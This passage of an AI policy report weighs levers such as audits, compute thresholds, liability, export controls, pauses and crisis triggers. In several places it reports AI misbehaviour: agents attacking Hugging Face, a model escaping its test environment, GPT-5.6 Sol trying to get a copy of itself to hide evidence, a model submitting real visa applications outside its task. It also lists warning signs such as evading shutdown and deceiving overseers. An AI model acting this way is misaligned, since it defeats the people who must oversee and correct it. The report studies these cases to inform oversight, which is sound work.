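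Legal immunity could make auditors less careful. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that the July bill would have protected licensed auditors from most lawsuits, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary to persuade firms to do audits, but it makes paying auditors independently and rechecking their work more important.

If AI progress stalls, audits are a worse investment than incident reports, because companies would pay every year for audits that found little change. Audits are most useful if progress continues at a pace that auditors can follow. If progress accelerates, a yearly audit could miss several generations of models.

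### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can keep up with rapid development because they work there continuously. They can see a model during training, talk to staff and follow up a suspicious result the same day. By contrast, METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. A permanent team could also compare each model with the next.

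The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for embedded evaluators in every frontier company, but it is less clear what they will accept in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's November arrangement "somewhat embedded". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force overseeing the voluntary Accord has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company could meet that deadline without giving the auditors much access.

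California's proposals are more specific. State-licensed evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed. The state would see their findings without redactions, so it could check the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Companies would have to prove that they complied, and a court could stop further model development until they did.

Wiblin acknowledges that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also start to share its assumptions, so the state should rotate them between companies and have them report to an outside supervisor. It would be a warning sign if an evaluator never disagreed with the company, or if the company took longer and longer to answer the evaluator's requests for information.

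Of the six levers, this one becomes the most useful if AI progress accelerates, because it can reveal what a company is doing before the public sees any product. It is also the hardest to justify if progress stalls, since scarce experts could then do more good elsewhere. A government could begin with a small team in each leading company and specify in the contract how it would expand or withdraw the team as the pace of progress changed.

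### Bodies that cannot act on what they learn

Reporting, testing and auditing requirements can all work as designed and still achieve nothing if the office receiving the results has no staff or powers. An essay on the July bill makes this criticism in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, whose experience is mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes.

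Such a failure is hard to see because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The exemption is reasonable, since a report might describe a security weakness that nobody has fixed. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without company names. The summary would be more useful if, along with the number of reports, it gave the typical time before an official replied, how many reports led to an inspection, and how many led a company to change something. If most reports received only an acknowledgement, the legislature would know that the office needed engineers or legal powers before it needed more reports.

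### Small firms and conflicting state laws

The fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on small firms. If an audit cost $2 million, to use an invented figure, it would take 0.4% of yearly revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 20% from one that earns $10 million. For this reason, Rep. Obernolte's office defended the July bill by pointing out that it ties its duties to large investments in AI research. Anthropic's draft bill would likewise cover only developers that build very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

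Such thresholds address most of the objection, but they have gaps. A small company could train a dangerous model cheaply by copying a larger company's methods. Exempt firms can also face indirect costs. Baker Botts expects the federal proposals to influence the safety terms that businesses negotiate with their AI suppliers. California has not settled who its new standards would cover. The governor's press release refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes them as applying to large frontier companies. Small firms have good reason to press for an answer before the bills are final.

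Another objection is that disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Reporting confidentially to the regulator reduces these risks if the regulator can keep the reports secure. A government office holding unredacted accounts of every frontier company's weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies, so the regulator should ask only for information it has the staff to use.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency about risks. The November version would override only weaker state laws, and Hashim and colleagues note that the two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, wouldn't override stronger ones either.

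A federal minimum lets states protect people with stricter rules if Congress acts timidly, but it leaves the variation among state rules in place. Some of this variation is harmless, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Differing definitions cause more trouble, because lawyers must decide for each state whether an event counts as an incident, often in the first hours after it happens. States could agree on a common definition and form while keeping their own deadlines and penalties.

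## Limits on training, release and access

When evaluators find that a model is dangerous, governments and companies need ways to limit it. They can restrict which models developers train, who may use them and which countries can buy AI chips. They can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Faster progress makes most of these limits more valuable, because the models are more dangerous. But it also makes many of them stop working sooner, because developers and rivals find other ways to reach the same capability more quickly.

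### Compute thresholds

Most laws on frontier AI identify the models they cover by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and 10^25 in the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. Developers know the number before training starts, so a duty can apply before the model exists. Few companies can afford such training, so the laws don't burden most of the industry, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

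A fixed number ages because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing:

compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At sixfold, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold, and at sixtyfold, about 2.8 × 10^22.

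The compute used for frontier models has more than quadrupled each year, so in two years the largest models could use at least 16 times as much as today's. A government that wants to regulate only the leading models would therefore have to raise its compute threshold, while one that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it.

The same efficiency gains also affect how fast AI could speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, and it did in 49% of runs. The share was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. A fixed threshold would therefore go out of date soonest when efficiency gains are fastest, which is also when governments would most need it.

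Developers can also improve a model without crossing the threshold. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute towards its total, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on the compute a model uses once it is running.

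The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold periodically. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without new legislation, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold will be up to six times too high if officials revise it yearly, and up to 1.6 times too high if they revise it every three months. But each reduction extends the rules to more developers and smaller data centres. Barnett expects thresholds to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can eventually train a dangerous model.

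Thresholds based on company size stay useful longer, because rich companies will probably continue to have the best models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act tied audits to a company's revenue and resources. A revenue threshold would not cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, so the law should also count research spending. Even then, it would not cover a small group that copies or steals a model.

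Capability thresholds would be closer to what governments care about. OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity, the text-prediction measure mentioned earlier. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. For now, a sensible law would use company size to decide who must report, and test results to decide which models need stricter safeguards. Compute would still give early warning that a company is about to train a large model.

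### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, describes a way to prepare for dangers that may never arrive. A company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known virus until expert testers have failed to get past the model's safeguards.

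People who disagree about the pace of progress can accept the same commitment, because it requires little of the company if no model ever meets the condition. Its value depends on whether a test detects the capability in time and whether the company is willing to accept the delay.

In September 2026, one such commitment worked roughly as intended. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. Axios reported that the company would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

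Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. It isn't clear whether any written commitment required this decision. OpenAI had moved on to a successor by early December, when Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

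Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company's revised policy had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that restricts one function of a model loses some sales, but a company that pauses can lose its lead. The loss is greatest when competitors are close and progress is fast, so companies are most likely to abandon voluntary commitments when keeping them would hurt the most.

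Legal enforcement helps only if the law covers the commitment that matters. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually works by. California can presumably enforce only the SB 53 framework.

The July FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's draft bill would have had the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Involving a court is a useful safeguard against abuse of the power. But if officials have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, they may not be able to do so until it is too late to prevent it. A failed safety test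 would be a better condition for intervening, because a regulator can establish it before anyone is in danger.

### Restricted release

Companies can restrict a dangerous model to customers they have vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. Governments can impose similar restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials who already have the legal power can act within weeks, much faster than a legislature can pass a new law.

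Faster progress makes restriction more useful because trusted defenders have a larger advantage over criminals during the adaptation window, before open-weight models catch up. But theft of a model's weights could end that window suddenly. Barnett puts the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, concluded in December 2024 that a government can't govern the technology if it can't control where a model's parameters go, so he made security the top priority in *Time's Up for AI Policy*.

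Restricting a model's release does not limit how the company uses it internally. In September 2026 Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they all did so, there would be less misuse, but governments would know less about how capable the best models were, and a few companies would control the strongest tools for research and defence. Regulators should therefore pair restricted release with reports on internal use and a published process for deciding who gets access.

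### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes companies pay for harm they cause, so they have a reason to prevent it. Officials do not have to predict the harm or choose the right safeguard, which is an advantage under deep uncertainty. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own models and can respond to a new danger without waiting for a new rule.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even if they comply with AI legislation. He also thinks liability alone isn't enough. A victim would have to show what the company did wrong, which is difficult without records of how the model behaved. Strict liability would remove that burden, because the company would pay whether or not it had been careless, but it could also deter small developers from releasing useful models.

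Neither rule gives a company enough reason to prevent a harm larger than it can pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the danger would justify.

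Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference. Since 1957 American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance, and they now also share the cost of a serious accident at any reactor, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others. AI insurers could also encourage safety by charging less for models that pass audits. But they would have little history to base their prices on, and a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

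Courts are also slow. BP reached its main settlement with American governments over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill more than five years after the explosion. If time horizons double every four months, they will double 15 times in five years, growing by a factor of about 33,000. But a company can respond to the prospect of a lawsuit long before a case reaches court, so slowness alone does not make liability useless.

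AI Futures Project raises a more serious objection, that liability does little in a close race. A company that stops using a possibly misaligned model loses its lead. If it keeps using the model, it may lose control of it, and then no court could make the company pay. The group concedes that the objection is weaker if the main danger is misuse, because courts would still exist to punish the company. It also concedes that liability may be worth having as part of a larger set of policies. Liability is best suited to harms that resemble ordinary accidents, such as an agent destroying a customer's records.

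### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has changed the rules several times. With fewer chips, Chinese developers have to wait until training becomes efficient enough for the chips they have:

delay in years = log(compute disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical country with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and shows what happens if smuggling doubles that country's supply.

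| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 18 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 11 months |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 5 months |

The formula assumes that both countries use equally efficient methods and that the second country's supply of chips does not otherwise grow. The real delay is probably shorter. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the frontier on general capability. Their developers may have more chips than the example assumes, or may be copying American models through distillation.

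AI chip smuggling is hard to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Barnett adds that smuggled chips would weaken any later agreement to limit AI, because inspectors could not find them in sales records.

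Efficiency gains shorten the delay before countries with fewer chips reach a given capability, but the leader can still use that capability on a larger scale. A country with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model. This matters most if AI systems do the research, because more copies then mean more researchers. Export controls could therefore become more important as progress accelerates, even though they delay each new capability by less.

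Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. That could make an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors can track new chips most easily when a few factories make nearly all of them. But Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty. He expects majorities in both parties to support stronger controls and action against smuggling.

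### The case for slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the programmer Simon Willison, they included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

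Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues for slowing down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents can do together. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to reveal how dangerous ones would behave. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study those faults.

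Amodei made more specific proposals in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

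These waits would probably gain less time than he wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because companies could continue their research with their previous AI, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the model of AI progress, but the reason would apply in most others. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's approach to slowing down slightly while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

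AI Futures Project wants the longer delay that its scenario *AI 2040* describes because it worries about concentrated power as well as misalignment. It argues that even if a company learned to control superintelligence, a handful of people would command it for some months and could use it to take over. Slowing down while dozens of companies catch up would reduce that danger. Public research would let each country see what the others were doing, and the threat of losing computing power would discourage countries from breaking the deal.

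Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until federal regulation is in place. Public opinion is closer to their position than to the president's. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

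### Where opponents disagree, and the evidence

President Trump rejected the September call to slow down. He called the claim that AI will take over a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The essay also reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", partly because he wants to keep export controls while asking for cooperation.

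The risk of slowing down only American companies depends largely on the size of the American lead. Open-weight models lag by about 126 days, so a 60-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up most of the lead on that measure. But many Chinese developers partly copy American models, so they might also slow down if they had less to copy. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Officials could check this by looking for important advances that appear first in Chinese models. If such advances were frequent, a slowdown by one country would be riskier.

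Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the whole industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In his view, then, companies can make such decisions separately. The pauses of 2026 partly support him:

- In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes.
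- In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.
- In November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Smaller research projects continued.

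All this shows that companies will pause alone for weeks, especially after an incident, but not that they would do so for a year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a pause involves. It was still unclear on 1 December whether OpenAI's September pause had ended, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that when OpenAI considered a wider slowdown that month, it was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

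Companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses how to reduce that risk. A government could reduce it further by granting a narrow exemption for safety agreements, with a regulator present at the companies' meetings.

Lost benefits are a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, still considers a full pause undesirable partly because of such losses. But clinical trials take most of the time needed to develop a drug, and hospitals and firms could keep using existing models during a pause. The loss from a pause depends on how much of AI's benefit comes from new models rather than better use of existing ones. The slow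 growth so far in finished software and measured profits suggests that better use would account for a good deal of the benefit.

Doubts about verification are harder to answer. Barnett, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, reports that training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors could find where such training might happen. But the finished model can run on a few chips, and no country could prove that it had deleted every copy. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify before anyone trains a dangerous model than afterwards. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals inspect them, but this would stop everything those chips were doing.

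Some countries might refuse to open military data centres, and secret research would be harder to find than chips. Nobody has yet tested these methods between rival countries. A trial inspection of one commercial data centre in each country would provide better evidence than further argument, and both governments could run one without agreeing to slow down.

Preparing to slow down is therefore much easier to justify than slowing down immediately. If AI progress stalls, governments lose little by having prepared, but a government that starts preparing only after a disaster may be too late to secure an enforceable agreement. Requiring companies to wait before using new models for AI research is a reasonable intermediate step, as long as nobody expects it to provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

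The table compares the limits in the three futures and marks where each one fails.

| Lever | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Works for longest, though efficiency gains still wear it down | Fails within about two years, as dangerous models fall below it | Fails within months |
| Threshold based on company size and spending | Works at low cost | Works for leading companies, but misses small or secret developers | Fails if its duties start only at public release |
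| Voluntary if-then commitments | Cost little, because few models meet the conditions | Work where the safeguard is cheap | Fail if companies drop them to keep up with rivals |
| Restricted release | Limited benefit, and may keep useful tools from defenders | Works until open-weight models catch up | Fails against dangerous internal use and stolen models |
| Liability and insurance | Work, because courts and insurers have time to learn | Work for harms that companies can afford to pay for | Fail if the harm exceeds a company's assets or disables the courts |
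| Export controls | Cost sales and bring little safety benefit | Delay rivals by months, less with smuggling | Limit how many copies rivals can run, but fail if Chinese chips catch up |
| Wait before using new models for AI research | Fails to justify its cost | Gives evaluators weeks to test each model | Gains months, but fails to provide a year or more |
| International pause | Fails to justify its cost | Hard to agree on, but feasible to verify in part | Most valuable, but fails if it starts after a dangerous model exists |

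## Setting triggers and preparing for a crisis

Once a government has chosen its policy levers, it has to decide when to use them. It can watch signposts, which are measures that show which possible future is unfolding. For some signposts, officials can agree in advance on a trigger, a value at which a named body must act or review its plan. Some crises will start before any trigger is reached, so the government must also settle who would take charge.

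### Writing a trigger

A usable trigger specifies a measure, its source, a level, a responsible body, an action and a deadline. "Respond if AI becomes dangerous at hacking" is too vague, because officials could disagree about all six. The table gives four examples for a hypothetical British government, with invented levels.

| Subject | Measure and source | Level | Body | Action and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
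| Cyber capability | Share of attempts in which a closed model takes over AISI's next, harder test network; AISI | 1 in 10 | National Cyber Security Centre | Tell hospitals, utilities and their suppliers which systems to repair or disconnect, within 14 days of the test |
| AI-led research | Pace of progress across all leading developers, compared with the pace before October 2025; outside assessors | 2 times | Technology ministry | Recalculate every other trigger for the faster pace and report to ministers, within 30 days |
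| Displacement | Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with other occupations; monthly payroll returns | Falls by 3% in six months | Department for Work and Pensions | Get a standby benefit ready to pay and ask parliament whether to pay it, within 30 days |
| Stall | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with AISI confirming that unreleased models are no better | Rises by less than 4 points in 12 months | Treasury | Propose which costly measures to suspend, within 90 days |

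The cyber trigger is based on results from closed models because a trigger based on open-weight models would be met only when criminals could already download the model. The deadline runs from the date of the test because the results may not be published until much later. AISI published its results for the hardened network nearly three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

For AI-led research, Sarma and colleagues suggest two other levels. Planners would revise their assumptions when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. The second is close to what planners want to know, but there is no agreed way to count "substantially automated" work, and the companies hold the data. Any trigger must specify in advance exactly which figure counts. Otherwise, a government could choose the figure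 that supports the conclusion it prefers. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up, for example, was much higher for Anthropic alone than with other companies included.

The displacement trigger compares occupations because a general recession would reduce employment in most of them. The comparison can't prove that AI caused a fall in employment, but people without work need an income whatever the cause.

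A trigger for a stall in AI progress should be slow to activate. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a rise of less than 4 points in a year would be a clear break from the trend. But the index could slow because companies hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a real stall would justify relaxing only the measures that respond to new capabilities, because use of existing models could keep growing.

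### Where to set the level

Officials can set the level with the same calculation as for switching between policy levers, which allows for growth during the delay:

trigger level = level at which protection is needed ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months and a response takes six months, the trigger must be set at about 35% of the capability level at which protection is needed. If officials also receive the measurement two months late, the total delay is eight months and the trigger drops to 25%.

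Suppose hospitals need protection once AI agents can complete 400-hour tasks, an invented figure. The trigger would then be 100 hours. Officials would see that reading two months later, when agents could already complete 141-hour tasks. Responding would take another six months, and by then agents could complete 400-hour tasks.

Infrequent meetings add to the delay. A committee that meets every three months may not discuss a result until three months after receiving it, which would bring the total to 11 months.

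| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 13% |
| 8 months | 45% | 25% | 6% |
| 11 months | 34% | 15% | 2% |

Triggers are of little use for slow responses if progress accelerates. With a two-month doubling time and an eight-month delay, the trigger would have to be set at 6% of the dangerous level, and current models may already have passed that point. A government that takes this possibility seriously should begin its slowest preparations now and keep triggers for responses it can complete in weeks.

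### The cost of false alarms

An early trigger will sometimes fire for a danger that never arrives. If the trigger is set at 25% of the dangerous level, capability still has to double twice after it fires, and progress might stall first. Measurement error can also cause false alarms. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, so it was unclear whether the model had passed a 20-hour trigger.

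Officials can limit the cost by doing the cheap part of a response first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a response costs £40 million and prevents a loss of £100 million. If the trigger fires for four dangers and only one arrives, the government spends £160 million to prevent a £100 million loss. Suppose instead that the first four months of the response are drafting and testing, which cost £2 million, and the last two months cost £38 million. The drafting must still start at 25%, but the expensive part can wait until the measured level reaches 50%. If the three false alarms fade before reaching 50%, the government spends £46 million in total.

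It would be reasonable to require a second, independent measure to confirm the first before the expensive part begins. Sarma and colleagues also prefer comparing several imperfect signals to relying on one. For the cheap part, waiting for a second measure probably wouldn't be worth the delay.

### Automatic action or a compulsory review

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment but warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and reached consumers very quickly. Policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Sarma and colleagues say this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute what a result means. Mengesha and colleagues add that people may disagree about whether AI has crossed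 a threshold, which can prevent them from acting together.

However, those milestones were not triggers in the sense used here, because no official had a duty to act when a model passed a bar exam. A trigger can require officials to respond without dictating what they decide. When British inflation misses its 2% target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining the miss and what the Bank intends to do. The letter doesn't change interest rates, but having to write it prevents the Bank from ignoring the miss. Similarly, a technology ministry could have 30 days to publish either the measure it would take or its reasons for taking none.

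A minister could still write a bland letter every time, so automatic action is better when it is cheap, reversible and urgent, such as sending hospitals a warning.

### Signs that a harm has changed in kind

Triggers based on yearly counts can miss a new kind of harm. For signs like the following, a single confirmed case outside a test should therefore be enough to force a review:

- An operator tries to stop an agent and can't, or later finds copies still running.
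- An agent deceives or locks out the people who could stop it.
- An agent keeps control of computers or money after its task has ended.
- An attack uses a method that specialists had thought impossible.
- Nobody can undo the damage, even with plenty of time and money.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, break the last of these into four questions: whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. If model weights are stolen, no one can contain the incident, because the owner can't recall the copies.

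Tests have already shown hints of some of these signs. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Officials should keep a separate list of such cases, because a growing list would be a reason to hold reviews sooner. Gradual disempowerment would produce no such incident, so its trigger should be a sustained fall in measures that change more slowly, such as labour's share of national income.

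### Who would respond in Britain

Officials might have hours instead of months to respond to an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, then asking who would detect it, which agency would lead the response, whom that agency would consult, and what legal powers it would need.

The UK could answer these questions through its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which tests whether government as a whole could respond to emergencies. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment, which covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. It was the first to include red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses.

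The National Capabilities Assessment has no proper set of AI scenarios, though, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. The national risk register treats AI as a chronic, long-term risk, so the ordinary planning process for sudden emergencies doesn't cover it. The risk assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Adding a few AI scenarios to the next National Capabilities Assessment would be an easy way to start, provided the Cabinet Office first names a lead department for each.

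The failure of the UK's influenza plan shows why preparing for a single scenario would not be enough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in 2024 that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and that officials virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. The strategy focused on coping with the effects of a pandemic, with too little attention to preventing its spread. A cyberattack plan would repeat this mistake if it assumed a criminal was in charge, when the attacker might be a group of AI agents with nobody directing them. Planners should start with capabilities that are useful in both cases, such as the power to disconnect a server.

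British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse after seven days unless parliament approves them, and after 30 days at most. They would be of little help if the model was running in an American data centre. The response team therefore needs a list of people to call at AI developers, cloud companies and foreign agencies, with a deputy for each.

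### American readiness and the Super Intelligence Force

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used three scenarios to look for similar gaps in the US government that might keep a warning from producing a response. A developer that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to report it. If a junior official heard about it, they might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that was good at AI research threatened national security. Even an official who understood the danger might have no plan to follow.

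They recommended regular interviews with employees of the leading developers, a hotline with trained staff, an AI emergency office and regular drills. If AI research began to run out of control, they wanted the government to halt development of the system, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours.

Since October 2026 the US has had a body that could take on some of this work, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026), so its report is due in February 2027. It is also reviewing how the government could respond better to incidents under existing legal authorities.

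An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In one of its first statements, the Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

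Progress since then has been slower. On 12 November the Force discussed national reporting standards and how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in early December. At its latest meeting with AI companies, the White House said it wanted the independent committee promised under the voluntary Accord to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026, in Czech).

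It is still unclear who would lead in a crisis. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department unit that deals with foreign states, criminals and fraud. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and disrupted a bank, the Force, the Justice Department and the government's cybersecurity agency could each reasonably expect to take charge. CNA describes the Force as a group of advisers, so a company that called it might still have to wait for someone with the power to act.

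### Which incidents to report abroad

Some incidents will cross borders, and governments need a rule for deciding which ones to raise with each other. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria that officials would apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, as many do for military AI?
3. Did AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did its developer lose control?
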